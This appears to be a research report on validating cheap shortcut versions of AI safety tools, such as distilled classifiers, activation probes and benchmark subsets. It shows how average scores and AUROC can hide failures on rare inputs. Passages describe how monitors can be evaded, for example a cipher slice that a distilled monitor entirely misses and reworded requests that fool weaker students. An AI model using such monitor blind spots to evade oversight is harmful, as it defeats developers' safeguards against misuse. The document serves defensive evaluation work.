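# Validating Cheap Versions of AI Safety Tools When Average Scores Hide Rare Failures

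## What is a shortcut version of a safety tool, and how is it approved?

Developers of large language models use safety tools to find out whether a model behaves dangerously or whether someone is trying to misuse it. Many of these tools are large neural networks or need to run a large network thousands of times, which takes a lot of computation. Developers therefore build approximations that need less. This report calls the approximation a shortcut and the original the full tool. Developers usually approve a shortcut once its average score on a test set is close to the full tool's. But dangerous inputs are rare, so a shortcut can score well on average and still fail on them.

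The most familiar safety tool is the monitor, a classifier that reads what users send to a model or what the model writes back, and flags harmful exchanges so that the developer can block them. The strongest monitors are themselves language models, and they have to process every exchange, including the overwhelming majority that are harmless. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, 2025), a post from the AI company Anthropic, estimates that filtering Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku adds about 25% to inference, the computation used to run a model rather than train it.

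A safety evaluation tests the model itself, often before release. The developer gives the model a fixed list of prompts, called a benchmark. A judge, often another language model, marks each answer safe or unsafe, and the score is the share of safe answers. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues, 2026) reports that running modern safety benchmarks in full can take hundreds of thousands of responses.

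A feature dictionary helps researchers interpret a language model's internal states, which are long lists of numbers that mean little to a human reader. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that rewrites each state as a few active entries from a large learned dictionary of features. Researchers then describe the entries in words and can watch for the worrying ones. They normally repeat this work for every new model, training a separate dictionary and describing up to millions of entries.

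### Four shortcuts

Distillation means training a small model (the student) to imitate the outputs of a large one (the teacher). Lee, Seong and colleagues (2024), in *HarmAug*, distilled Llama-Guard-3, a monitor with 8 billion parameters, into a student with 435 million. They had one language model write 100,000 harmful instructions and two others write a refusal and a harmful answer to each, and Llama-Guard-3 labelled the results. The student learned from these examples plus an existing labelled dataset by minimising

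(1 − λ) · KL(teacher ‖ student) + λ · cross-entropy(label, student)

The full tool is Llama-Guard-3, and the student approximates its verdicts at about a quarter of the cost. In the student's training loss, the KL term measures how far the student's probability of harm is from the teacher's, and the cross-entropy term penalises the student for departing from the yes/no label. The weight λ, set to 0.5, balances the two terms.

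An activation probe is a small classifier that reads the internal states of the model it monitors, so it doesn't need a second language model. The simplest version multiplies the state at each token by a learned weight vector, averages the results over the prompt, and flags the prompt if the average passes a threshold. The probe adds almost no computation because the model already computes those states in order to answer. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that a probe on every layer of Gemma 3 27B needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with roughly 8 billion for a pass through the much smaller Gemma 3 4B. *When Do Model Internals Help?* (2026) points out that a probe saves less computation if it needs the states of a model other than the one answering, because that other model has to process the text first.

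Kramár, Engels and colleagues built probes of this sort at Google DeepMind to catch requests for help with cyberattacks (*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, 2026). The full tool there is a language model prompted to classify the same requests. They trained their probes on labelled prompts, while Cunningham, Wei and colleagues trained theirs on the probabilities a large classifier assigned, so the latter probe is also a distilled monitor.

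A probe can also replace a calculation. One way to detect that a model is making things up is to ask it the same question about ten times, group the answers by meaning, and compute the semantic entropy

H = −Σ pₖ log pₖ

where pₖ is the share of answers in group k. Ten answers that all mean "Paris" give zero; five for Paris and five for Rome give log 2, about 0.69. This works, but it multiplies the cost of answering by five to ten. Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, ran the full procedure on a set of training questions and then fitted a linear probe that predicts, from the internal states behind a single answer, whether the entropy would come out high or low.

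This is amortization, which means training a predictor once to replace a long computation that would otherwise be repeated for every input. *Hallucination reduction with CASAL* (2025) gives the general form for optimization problems. If θ*(x) is the solution at input x, amortization trains one function g such that g(x) ≈ θ*(x), instead of searching for each solution separately. *RRISE* (2026), which amortizes a robustness test based on repeated noisy runs, writes the total compute for m queries as C(m) = C_train + m · C_test. If the full computation takes F per input, the shortcut starts to save compute overall after about C_train / (F − C_test) queries. For a semantic entropy probe, nearly all of C_train goes into running the full procedure on the training questions, and C_test is close to zero, so the break-even point is roughly the number of training questions. Each query after that adds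 almost no compute, which is why amortization is tempting for anything that runs on live traffic.

Researchers shorten evaluations by dropping items. *tinyBenchmarks* (Maia Polo, Weber and colleagues, 2024) showed that 100 curated questions are enough to estimate a model's score on MMLU, a general-knowledge test with 14,000 questions. Spagliardi and colleagues found that about 556 randomly chosen items from SafetyBench, a multiple-choice safety test with 11,435 items, ranked models in nearly the same order as the full benchmark. Here the full tool is the complete benchmark, and the shortcut is a subset that approximates the score or rank a model would get on the complete benchmark.

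For dictionaries, the saving comes from sharing one across several models. In *SharedSAE*, Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) trained one dictionary for four language models of about a billion parameters each. Each model has its own encoder and decoder to translate its internal states into and out of the dictionary. The full tool is a set of four dedicated SAEs. The shared version approximates their reconstructions of the internal states and, if it works, lets researchers write the descriptions once for all four models.

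A shortcut may also run before the full tool. In this arrangement, called a cascade, the shortcut screens every input and passes only some of them on. In Cunningham, Wei and colleagues' production system, a probe screens all exchanges and passes about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier. The larger classifier never receives the rest, so it cannot catch a harmful exchange that the probe lets through.

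### Scoring a monitor

Suppose a monitor processes 10,000 inputs, of which 100 are harmful. The numbers are invented.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Harmless | 99 | 9,801 | 9,900 |

Recall is the share of harmful inputs that the monitor flags, 80 out of 100, or 80%. The miss rate is one minus recall, or 20%. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless inputs that it flags, 99 out of 9,900, or 1%. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, 80 out of 179, or about 45%, even though the FPR is only 1%. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × 80 / (2 × 80 + 99 + 20) ≈ 0.57.

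Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is 98.8%. A monitor that never flags anything would score 99.0% on the same inputs, so accuracy alone is nearly useless here.

Most monitors output a score, and the developer picks the threshold above which a score counts as a flag. Lowering the threshold raises both recall and FPR. AUROC summarizes performance across all thresholds. It is the area under the plot of recall against FPR, and it equals the probability that the monitor scores a random harmful input above a random harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. But a developer who cannot tolerate an FPR above 1% uses only the leftmost hundredth of that plot, so AUROC mostly measures performance at thresholds they would never use. For this reason, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues regard ordinary AUROC as unreliable at low FPRs and plot the FPR on a logarithmic scale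 from 0.1% to 10%.

All of these are aggregate metrics: each boils a whole test set down to one number.

### Same accuracy, different verdicts

A second monitor could produce the same table, with identical recall, FPR, F1 and accuracy, but miss a different 20 harmful inputs and raise its 99 false alarms on different harmless ones. The two monitors would then disagree on 238 inputs, 40 of them harmful. Replacing the first monitor with the second would let through a quarter of the harmful inputs that the developer used to catch, without changing any score in the previous paragraphs.

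Fidelity does change. It is the share of inputs on which a shortcut gives the same verdict as the full tool, and here it is 97.6% over all inputs but only 60% over the harmful ones. In general, if two yes/no monitors have the same accuracy a, and a is at least one half, the fraction of inputs on which they agree can be anywhere from 2a − 1 to 1.

The distinction comes from Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021), in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, who measured fidelity as the share of test inputs on which student and teacher rank the same label first. They found that students often differ a good deal from their teachers, even when the student has the capacity to copy the teacher exactly. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) also reports fidelity always below 100%, and *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) finds that in language models,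 a student's performance is only weakly related to how often it agrees with its teacher.

Fidelity figures also need care, because accurate models can agree often without one having copied the other. Stanton and colleagues imagine three independently trained models with accuracies of 55%, 75% and 95%. The weakest can agree with the strongest on at most 60% of inputs, while the middle one must agree with it on at least 70%. As a control, they distil a second student from an unrelated teacher and check whether the real student agrees with its own teacher more often than the second student agrees with that same teacher.

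Language models with equal scores on safety tests can also get different results on individual items. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) compared 8,911 pairs of models on eight benchmarks with about 5,000 usable items. In 41 pairs, the two models were too close in measured ability for a 40-item test to distinguish them on any benchmark. The typical pair in this group still got opposite verdicts on 1,052 items.

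### The usual approval argument

Nobody writes the argument out formally, but it runs roughly like this. Run the full tool and the shortcut on the same held-out test set. Reduce each to an aggregate metric. If the two numbers are close and the shortcut is much cheaper, let the shortcut take over. These are the sorts of numbers involved:

| Shortcut | Aggregate metric | Full tool | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
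| Distilled monitor (Lee and colleagues) | Mean F1 over four test sets | 0.708 | 0.736 |
| Probe (Kramár and colleagues) | Weighted error, lower is better | 2.04% | 2.64% |
| 556 SafetyBench items (Spagliardi and colleagues) | Rank correlation with the full benchmark | 1 | 0.90 |
| Shared dictionary (Ognev and colleagues) | Mean explained variance | 0.831 | 0.803 |

In the probe's row, the full tool is Gemini 2.5 Flash. The weighted error combines false alarms and misses from nine datasets. A false alarm on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as a miss. Explained variance is the share of the variation in a model's internal states that the dictionary reproduces. The shared dictionary achieves 96.6% of the explained variance of the dedicated ones.

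Comparing average scores is reasonable up to a point, since it is easy to do and a shortcut with a bad average is certainly a bad shortcut. But approving a shortcut for its good average also requires evidence that tools with similar averages make similar mistakes, and that evidence is rarely provided. Lee and colleagues' student beats its teacher on mean F1, so it must disagree with the teacher on some inputs because, as Stanton and colleagues note, a student that matched its teacher perfectly could not outperform it. We can't tell from the mean whether those disagreements fall on harmless chatter or on the tail, meaning the rare inputs where a wrong verdict does the most harm.

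Some people who build shortcuts are careful about this. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues report large savings "with minimal regressions in performance on held-out test sets", but warn that their classifiers still need testing by attackers who target them directly. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues put their production system through an estimated 1,736 hours of such attacks. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues cut a suite of 5,255 items to 75 and judge the result mainly by how well it recovers the full score. They say that a successful cut does not show that the benchmark predicts safety in deployment.

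### Rare in what?

An input can be rare in traffic, meaning that users seldom send it. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues assume that harmful inputs make up a negligible fraction of real use and leave them out of their cost estimates. The production system of Cunningham, Wei and colleagues flagged 0.05% of traffic, or one query in 2,000. Harmful inputs are much more common in test sets. The 2025 Anthropic experiments used around 6,500 harmful test prompts, so an attack that is rare in real use may be common in the test.

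An input can also be rare in the test set. AIR-Bench 2024, one of the benchmarks that Spagliardi and colleagues study, spreads 5,694 prompts over 314 risk categories, about 18 each. A model that failed every prompt in an average-sized category would lose about 0.3 percentage points from its overall score. The remedy in this case is to score each slice (a named subset such as one language or one harm category) separately, and to add items to any slice that has too few to score.

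Finally, an input can be rare in the shortcut's training data. Lee and colleagues generated their 100,000 instructions because the harmful requests in existing datasets were not varied enough. Kramár and colleagues left very long prompts out of the training data for most of their probes because including them made training 22 times as expensive, but they included long prompts in the test set, so they could measure how the omission affected performance. A developer who tests only on a held-out portion of the training data cannot measure such an effect, however large that portion is.

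## How can a shortcut match the average and still fail on the dangerous inputs?

If dangerous inputs make up 1% of a test set, they can move the average by at most one percentage point. When the shortcut's average differs from the full tool's by about one point, the shortcut could be failing on every dangerous input or making ordinary errors across the test set.

The same holds for disagreement. Suppose a shortcut and its full tool disagree on a fraction e of the test inputs, and a slice makes up a fraction p of those inputs. Write d for the disagreement rate inside the slice and d′ for the rate outside it. Then

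e = p · d + (1 − p) · d′

Since d′ can't be negative, p · d is at most e, so

d ≤ e / p

A rate can't exceed 100%, so the full bound is the smaller of 1 and e/p. The shortcut reaches the bound when every disagreement falls inside the slice. If e is 1%, the disagreement rate in the slice can reach 5% when the slice is 20% of the test set, 50% when it is 2%, and 100% when it is 1% or less.

This is a special case of a known result about risk. *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (Li, Namkoong and Xia, 2024) studies a model's highest average loss on any subpopulation that makes up at least a share α of the whole. This equals the average loss over the worst-off α of the population, called conditional value at risk in finance. For yes/no errors, *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026) gives this worst case as the error rate divided by α, provided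 the error rate is no larger than α.

Most real traffic is harmless, and almost any two monitors agree on most harmless inputs, so the examples below measure e only on harmful prompts.

### A worked example

Suppose a test set contains 5,000 harmful prompts, 50 of which are requests in an unusual cipher. The full tool catches 98% of the cipher requests and 98% of the other prompts, while the shortcut catches none of the cipher requests.

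| | Prompts | Full tool catches | Shortcut catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare slice | 50 | 49 (98.0%) | 0 (0%) |
| Everything else | 4,950 | 4,851 (98.0%) | 4,900 (99.0%) |
| Total | 5,000 | 4,900 (98.0%) | 4,900 (98.0%) |

Both tools have 98.0% recall. A developer who compares only overall recall would approve the shortcut, and anyone who knows the cipher would then get every request past it.

Overall fidelity does little to reveal the failure either. The tools disagree on 49 of the 50 prompts in the slice, and both miss the other one. Outside the slice, the full tool misses 99 prompts and the shortcut misses 50. If those 50 are all among the 99, the tools disagree on another 49 prompts. That makes 98 disagreements out of 5,000, or a fidelity of 98.04%. The overall disagreement rate e is then 1.96% and the slice's share of the prompts p is 1%, so e/p is above 1 and the bound can't rule out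 any rate of disagreement within the slice.

A developer who knows only the shortcut's recall r can calculate a similar bound. The shortcut misses a fraction 1 − r of the harmful prompts, so its miss rate inside the slice can be as high as (1 − r)/p. At 98% recall it can miss 100 prompts, twice the number in this slice, so it could miss every prompt in the slice. Scoring the slice separately would reveal that failure, but detecting a smaller gap reliably would take more than 50 prompts.

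### What hides the failure, and what causes it

Low frequency partly explains why the average hides the failure in this example. If the shortcut had matched the full tool outside the slice, it would have caught 4,851 prompts and scored 97.0%. Many developers would accept a one-point drop for a much cheaper monitor. This dilution happens because the average weights each slice by its frequency in the test set, regardless of how much harm a miss would do.

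Averages can hide rare successes as well as rare failures. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) compares two hypothetical attacks that guess whether a model was trained on a particular user's record. The first is always right about a known 0.1% of users and guesses at random for everyone else. The second is right 50.05% of the time for any user. Both have the same average accuracy, but only the first exposes any users.

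The other half of the explanation is that the shortcut caught 49 more ordinary prompts than the full tool did, which exactly offset the 49 catches it lost in the slice. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) notes that accuracy can stay the same even when 3% of a model's answers change, if some become right while others become wrong. Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) called such changes flips in *Accuracy is Not All You Need* and found them in language models compressed by several methods.

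Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, has since measured how common this is, using published item-by-item results for 1,707 pairings of a compressed model with its original on some task. In the median pairing, 12% of items changed from right to wrong or back, while accuracy moved by only 2.2 points. Accuracy was identical in 145 pairings, yet in half of these at least 7.2% of items had changed. In the most extreme case, on a test of 198 questions, 34 answers became wrong and 34 others became correct. Singh warns against treating that case as typical, since exact ties come easily on small tests and the model was an older community compression. These figures show that gains and losses often cancel out in the average, but not whether the losses are concentrated on rare or dangerous items.

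Errors cancel between slices too. Yao, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Coresets Before Score Sets*, estimated the scores of 18 language models on 35 benchmarks from small subsets of the prompts. With 80 random prompts, the estimate of a model's overall score was off by 8.4% on average, but the estimates for five separate capabilities, such as coding and mathematics, were off by 21.3%. Overestimates for some capabilities offset underestimates for others. Independent errors would cancel by about this much, since averaging five of equal size shrinks the error by a factor of about √5, or 2.2, compared with 2.5 here.

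Dilution and cancellation explain why an average fails to show a bad slice. They don't explain why a shortcut would do badly on one in the first place. One reason is the training loss. Wang (2026), in *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses*, writes the objective of distillation as

minimise over S: E[ distance(T(x), S(x)) ]

where T is the teacher, S is the student, and the average E runs over the inputs x that the developer distils on. When a student is too small to copy everything, this average determines what it gives up. Suppose it trains on 100,000 prompts, 100 of them in the cipher, and has room to learn one more pattern. Learning the cipher would cut the loss by 0.9 on each of 100 prompts, a total of 90. A slight refinement that cuts the loss by 0.01 on each of 20,000 ordinary prompts saves 200, so training favours the refinement. A student with room for both would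 face no such choice, though Stanton and colleagues' results suggest that it might still fail to copy its teacher.

Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong (2020), in *Distributionally Robust Losses for Latent Covariate Mixtures*, point out that minimising average loss doesn't guarantee a low loss on every subpopulation. They propose minimising the loss on the worst subpopulation of a given size. This worked on their relatively small prediction tasks, but Li and colleagues argue that the method often takes too much computation and doesn't scale to deep networks, and they test only finished models.

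Finally, the test set may have a different mix of inputs from the one the shortcut will face. If the cipher's share of harmful requests rises from 1% to q, the shortcut's recall becomes

(1 − q) × 99.0%

Once attackers learn that the cipher works and use it for half of all harmful requests, the shortcut's recall falls to about 49.5%, while the full tool would still catch 98%. The original test result was correct for the original mix of requests, but that mix has changed.

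The false-alarm rate at a given threshold can shift in the same way. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) tested probes on AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants malicious instructions in what an AI agent reads. Thresholds chosen to keep the false-alarm rate below 10% produced rates of 18.7% to 20.0% on the test cases. Kramár and colleagues reduce the risk of overlooking such shifts by setting thresholds on one kind of data and testing on others. They measure error rates separately for long prompts, multi-turn conversations and known jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safeguards).

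The ranking of candidate monitors can depend on the inputs used to test them. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues retrained only the last layers of a large model as a classifier. On data like the training data, this classifier had about the same loss as much smaller ones, but it did far better on the test set, which included unfamiliar attacks. A developer who chose by loss on the familiar data would have rejected a better monitor.

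### Why AUROC is a weak guard

AUROC covers every threshold, so performance at low FPRs has little effect on it, just as a rare slice has little effect on accuracy. The part of the plot below an FPR of 0.1% is 0.001 wide and at most 1 high, so it contributes at most 0.001 to the area. A monitor that catches nothing at FPRs up to 0.1% and everything above that has an AUROC of 0.999. Carlini and colleagues observe that FPRs above 50%, where no practical attack would operate, account for more than half of the score.

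AUROC averages over all harmful inputs, so it also gives little weight to a rare slice of them. If a monitor ranks 1% of the harmful inputs below every harmless one, its AUROC falls by at most 0.01.

Gao's measurements show how large the gap can be. A monitor for high-stakes requests had an AUROC of 0.957 but caught only 64% of them at a threshold meant to keep false alarms below 5%. That threshold was stricter than necessary, with false alarms at only 0.7%. On AgentDojo, another monitor had an AUROC of 0.922 but caught none of 38 cases that contained unsafe behaviour. However, it raised no alarms at all at its threshold, and its AUROC scores single attempts while the detection figure counts groups of ten. Even so, a developer who saw only the two AUROCs would have had no reason to expect such poor detection.

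AUROC and recall at low false-positive rates (FPRs) can move in opposite directions. Gao retrained a probe that predicts refusals, using an objective that counts only FPRs up to 10%. AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but recall at the 10% FPR target rose from 77.8% to 81.1%. Choosing the probe with the higher AUROC would therefore have meant choosing the one with lower recall at that target. This retraining does not reliably improve probes, however, since the same approach with a 5% target cut recall from 71.9% to 57.4%.

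Cunningham, Peng and colleagues instead use the area under their log-scaled plot. Scaled so that a perfect monitor scores 1, this is

A_log = (1 / ln 100) · ∫ R(f) / f df, for f from 0.001 to 0.1

where R(f) is recall at FPR f. Dividing by f gives each tenfold range equal weight. FPRs from 0.1% to 1% make up half the score, compared with less than a hundredth of ordinary AUROC. A monitor that catches nothing below 1% and everything above it scores 0.99 on AUROC and 0.5 on the log-scaled version. The obvious alternative is to report recall at one low FPR, as Carlini and colleagues do alongside the full curve, but Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found that too noisy.

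*Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (He, Sel and colleagues, 2026) compares a probe that needs evidence from several passages with one that relies on the single most suspicious passage. Averaged over two biology test sets, the first probe's AUROC was 98.2% and the second's was 95.8%. Their log-scaled scores were much further apart, at about 82% and 56%.

But that 56% is itself an average. The second probe scored 93.4% on a set of jailbreak attempts and 19.6% on a collection of biology conversations. Log-scaling changes how much each FPR counts, but not the mix of inputs. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues calculate recall at each FPR over a pool of about 6,500 harmful prompts, so a monitor could miss every prompt in a group of 65 and lose at most one point. They also average the scores of trained models over three runs with the data in different orders, which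 can hide one bad run.

The log-scaled plot also doesn't cover very low FPRs. The system built by Cunningham, Wei and colleagues flags 0.05% of traffic, so its FPR is roughly 0.05% or less, which is below the left end of the plot. The comparison is inexact because many of the harmless test prompts were chosen to look suspicious, which raises the measured FPR above what ordinary traffic would give. A developer planning to run a monitor at such a low rate would still need to measure recall directly at that rate.

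### When the average is good evidence

None of this makes aggregate agreement useless. If every slice that matters is large, the bound works in the developer's favour. Let t be the highest disagreement rate the developer will accept in any important slice, and p_min the share of the smallest such slice. Then

e ≤ t · p_min

guarantees that every important slice is acceptable, without testing any of them separately. For a monitor that handles two languages in equal shares, with t at 5%, overall disagreement of 2.5% or less is enough. The guarantee covers only the mix of inputs inside each slice that the test set represents.

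Li and colleagues instead fix the acceptable loss and find the smallest share such that every subpopulation at least that large meets it. They call this share a certificate of robustness. For yes/no disagreement, it is e/t. In the worked example, with t again at 5%, it is 1.96/5, or about 39%. Fidelity of 98.04% therefore guarantees at most 5% disagreement only in subpopulations that contain at least 39% of the harmful prompts.

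One objection is that the bound is too pessimistic because it covers every possible slice, including the set of inputs on which the two tools disagree, where the disagreement rate is 100% by definition. Li and colleagues address this by letting the developer choose which attributes define a subpopulation, such as prompt length, and by basing the minimum size on a real group that needs protection. In their example of predicting doses of the blood thinner warfarin, the smallest racial group among patients aged 50 or over suggested a minimum of 5%. Errors varied much more across groups defined by both age and race than across groups defined by either alone, so a short list of one-attribute slices may miss the worst group.

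Small slices are also safe if errors fall evenly. Suppose a shortcut copies the full tool but reverses a random 1% of verdicts. The expected disagreement is then 1% in every slice, however rare, and the average is the right number to look at. This requires that the chance of disagreement be the same in every slice. We can't tell from e whether it is, because the same e is compatible with even errors and with errors concentrated in one slice. Wang cites studies in which distillation affected some classes and groups more than others, which is reason to doubt that errors fall evenly in distilled models.

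## What do neural networks lose when they are compressed?

To test whether compression errors are spread evenly, researchers have compared many kinds of neural network with their compressed versions, class by class or input by input. Besides distillation, they have studied pruning, which sets some of a network's weights to zero, and quantization, which stores each weight with fewer bits.

### Pruned image classifiers

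In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) compressed image classifiers for three datasets, the largest of which was ImageNet, with 1,000 classes. Even without compression, two networks trained on the same data give somewhat different answers because training starts from random weights, so the researchers trained 30 networks for each setting and compared the groups.

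For each class, they subtracted each network's overall accuracy from its accuracy on that class. They then used a t-test to compare these differences between the 30 compressed and 30 uncompressed networks, and counted the class as affected if p was at most 0.05. Because of the subtraction, a class doesn't count as affected if its accuracy fell only as much as overall accuracy did.

They also compared single images. Let m₀(x) be the label that the unpruned networks most often give to image x, and mₜ(x) the most common label among networks with a fraction t of their weights removed. The image is a Pruning Identified Exemplar (PIE) if

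mₜ(x) ≠ m₀(x)

This definition doesn't use the correct label, so a researcher can look for PIEs in unlabelled data. The ImageNet results were as follows.

| Compression | Overall accuracy | Affected classes (of 1,000) | PIEs (of 50,000 images) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.68% | – | – |
| 30% pruned | 76.46% | 68 | 1,819 |
| 50% pruned | 75.87% | 170 | 2,193 |
| 70% pruned | 75.02% | 372 | 3,073 |
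| 90% pruned | 72.60% | 637 | 5,136 |
| 16-bit weights | 76.65% | 58 | 2,019 |
| 8-bit, fixed-point | 76.46% | 119 | 2,093 |
| 8-bit, dynamic range | 76.10% | 144 | 2,193 |

Removing half the weights lowered accuracy by only 0.8 points but affected 170 classes. Some of these improved after pruning, but the average loss was far larger than the average gain. In CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces, the images that pruned and unpruned networks tended to classify differently (pruning-identified exemplars, or PIEs) were disproportionately photographs with rare attributes.

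The smaller numbers in the table are weak evidence, though. A test with a 5% threshold flags about 50 of 1,000 classes by chance, so 58 or 68 affected classes is close to what chance would produce. The PIE counts have a similar problem, because storing weights in 16 bits barely changes a network, yet it produced more PIEs than 30% pruning did. Most of those 2,000 or so images probably reflect differences between training runs, and comparing two groups of unpruned networks would show how many. The results for 70% and 90% pruning are much too large to be explained by chance or by differences between training runs.

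In Hooker and colleagues' results, whether quantization does less uneven damage than pruning depends on how the two are compared. They conclude that it does, because 8-bit quantization, their most aggressive, affected 119 classes while 90% pruning affected 637, but those settings differ by almost four points in overall accuracy. At the same accuracy of 76.46%, 8-bit quantization affected more classes than 30% pruning, which affected 68. Quantization looks better when the methods are compared by storage, since 8-bit weights take a quarter of the space of the original 32-bit ones, and 70% pruning, which leaves 30% of the weights, affected 372 classes.

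Pruned networks were also less accurate on degraded images, and a test set of clean images would have missed almost all of this loss. On clean images, a 90% pruned network was about 5% less accurate than an unpruned one, in relative terms. The gap grew to 8% when the researchers changed the brightness and to 40% when they added a type of speckled noise.

### Is every disagreement a loss?

A disagreement does no harm if the input has no clear right answer. To find out what PIEs look like, Hooker and colleagues had 85 people describe 1,230 images without knowing which were PIEs.

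| Description | PIEs | Other images |
|---|---|---|
| Label wrong, or image insufficient to determine it | 20.1% | 8.9% |
| Several objects that could each be the label | 59.2% | 39.5% |
| Requires telling apart very similar classes | 43.6% | 8.9% |
| Blurred, pixelated or otherwise degraded | 13.7% | 14.4% |

The objection is partly right. More than half of the PIEs show several objects, and when the original and pruned networks pick different ones, neither is necessarily wrong. The unpruned networks also did badly on these images, with 39.8% accuracy on PIEs against 76.8% on the whole test set. On most PIEs, then, there was no correct answer for pruning to change. But the largest relative difference is in fine distinctions that do have right answers, such as telling a rock crab from a fiddler crab. Safety tools have to make similar distinctions, for instance between a chemistry student's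 question and a poisoner's.

*A Tale Of Two Long Tails* (D'souza, Nussbaum and colleagues, 2021) tests a way to separate rare but learnable examples from mislabelled ones. A developer would want to collect more of the rare examples and relabel or discard the mislabelled ones. The researchers built training sets in which they knew which examples were which. In ordinary training, the network gave both kinds similarly low probabilities, so its confidence could not be used to distinguish them. When the researchers added altered copies of the examples the network was least sure about, its confidence rose on the rare examples and mostly stayed low on the mislabelled ones.

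Wang likewise notes that, in distillation, a student may differ from its teacher because it has corrected one of the teacher's mistakes. Disagreements are therefore a good place to look for failures, but someone still has to check which model was right.

### Why students don't match their teachers

Under the loss-based argument in the previous section, a student fails to match its teacher because the student is too small. Stanton and colleagues ruled out that explanation by giving the student the same architecture as the teacher. On MNIST, an easy set of handwritten digits, the student agreed with its teacher on over 99% of test images once it had enough examples. On CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, agreement stayed below 80% even with 50,000 extra generated images.

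Stanton and colleagues trained student networks to imitate a teacher network on CIFAR-100. Students trained on little data were more accurate than the teacher. As the researchers added training images, the students agreed with the teacher more but became less accurate. When the teacher was three networks with averaged predictions, agreement and accuracy rose together, though agreement remained far from complete.

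They then examined possible causes. Larger students were hardly more faithful. Results were similar with another network design, with the larger ImageNet dataset, and on a text task (classifying film reviews as positive or negative), so the problem was not limited to one design or to small images.

Stanton and colleagues tested whether the student had seen too few examples, or the wrong ones, by altering the training images in many ways and by distilling on images the teacher had never trained on. The best method reached 86% agreement with a group of five teachers, compared with 84.5% for a standard recipe. Control students that had learned from an unrelated teacher often agreed with the group nearly as well. Much of the 86% therefore comes from the student and the teachers both being right, and there is little sign of copying.

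What remained was optimization, the process that adjusts the student's weights to reduce its loss. The student often failed to match the teacher even on the images used for distillation. In a simplified experiment, agreement on those images was 79% after 300 passes through the data and 83% after 5,000. A perfect solution existed, because the student could simply have had the teacher's weights. To see whether training could find it, Stanton and colleagues started the student from a mixture

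starting weights = λ · teacher's weights + (1 − λ) · random weights

With λ at 0.25 or below, training settled on a worse solution that disagreed with the teacher on many images. With λ at 0.375, agreement rose to nearly 100%. So the student was large enough to match the teacher, but ordinary training from a random start didn't find that solution. This is good evidence for the networks tested, but size could still be an additional problem for a student with a twentieth of its teacher's parameters, like the distilled monitor built by Lee and colleagues.

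More recent work suggests that fidelity is still worth improving. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* found that on small datasets, students that agree more with their teachers also gain more from distillation. In Stanton and colleagues' experiments with groups of teachers, the most faithful student was always the best calibrated: its predicted probabilities best matched how often it was right. Calibration matters for a monitor because the developer sets a threshold on its scores.

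None of these experiments measured whether the disagreements fall on rare inputs.

### Distilled code models

In *A Metamorphic Testing Perspective on Knowledge Distillation for Language Models of Code*, Awal, Rochan and Roy (2025) looked more closely at how students differ from teachers. Their teachers were CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT, two language models that classify code. The tasks were to decide whether two pieces of code do the same thing (clone detection) and whether a piece of code has a security flaw (vulnerability prediction). Three distillation methods produced students whose accuracy was mostly within three points of their teachers'.

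Their framework, MetaCompress, gives both models the same inputs and checks four relations:

- The student predicts the same label as the teacher.
- The student's probabilities are close to the teacher's, with a KL divergence of at most 0.5.
- Where the teacher is at least 90% confident, the student gives the same label with at least 90% confidence.
- Within each band of teacher confidence, the two models are about equally accurate.

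The widely quoted figure of 62% is the worst result on the third relation, for one GraphCodeBERT student on vulnerability prediction. It covers only inputs on which the teacher was confident. A student that gives the same label as the teacher with 80% confidence still counts as a violation, so the figure does not mean that 62% of verdicts changed.

For replacing one monitor with another, the first relation is more useful. Students disagreed with their teachers on 3% to 7% of clone-detection inputs and on 29% to 36% of vulnerability inputs. The teachers themselves were only about 61% accurate on the vulnerability task, where guessing gives roughly 50%. Two classifiers with accuracies of 60.8% and 59.3% and independent errors would disagree on about 48% of inputs. The students disagreed with their teachers less often than that, so they had copied something, though much less than their nearly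 equal accuracies suggest.

Awal and colleagues also attacked the models by renaming variables, which leaves a program's behaviour unchanged. They attacked each model only on inputs it had classified correctly before the renaming. In clone detection, one attack fooled the CodeBERT teacher on 16.9% of these inputs and one of its students on 48.6%, although their ordinary accuracies were 96.7% and 93.1%. In a few settings with GraphCodeBERT, however, the student was harder to fool than the teacher.

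Panichella's *Metamorphic-Based Many-Objective Distillation of LLMs for Code-related Tasks* had already found that distilled code models were about four times less robust to such changes, and proposed a distillation method called MORPH to fix this. Awal and colleagues tested MORPH students and found that most were still easier to fool than their teachers. A developer who distils a monitor should expect the same weakness, since attackers can reword a request as easily as rename a variable.

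### Compressed language models

The image classifiers above were tiny by current standards, so their percentages are weak evidence about today's models. But the method of comparing models item by item still applies, and so does the finding that compression changes answers mostly on inputs that were hard for the original model.

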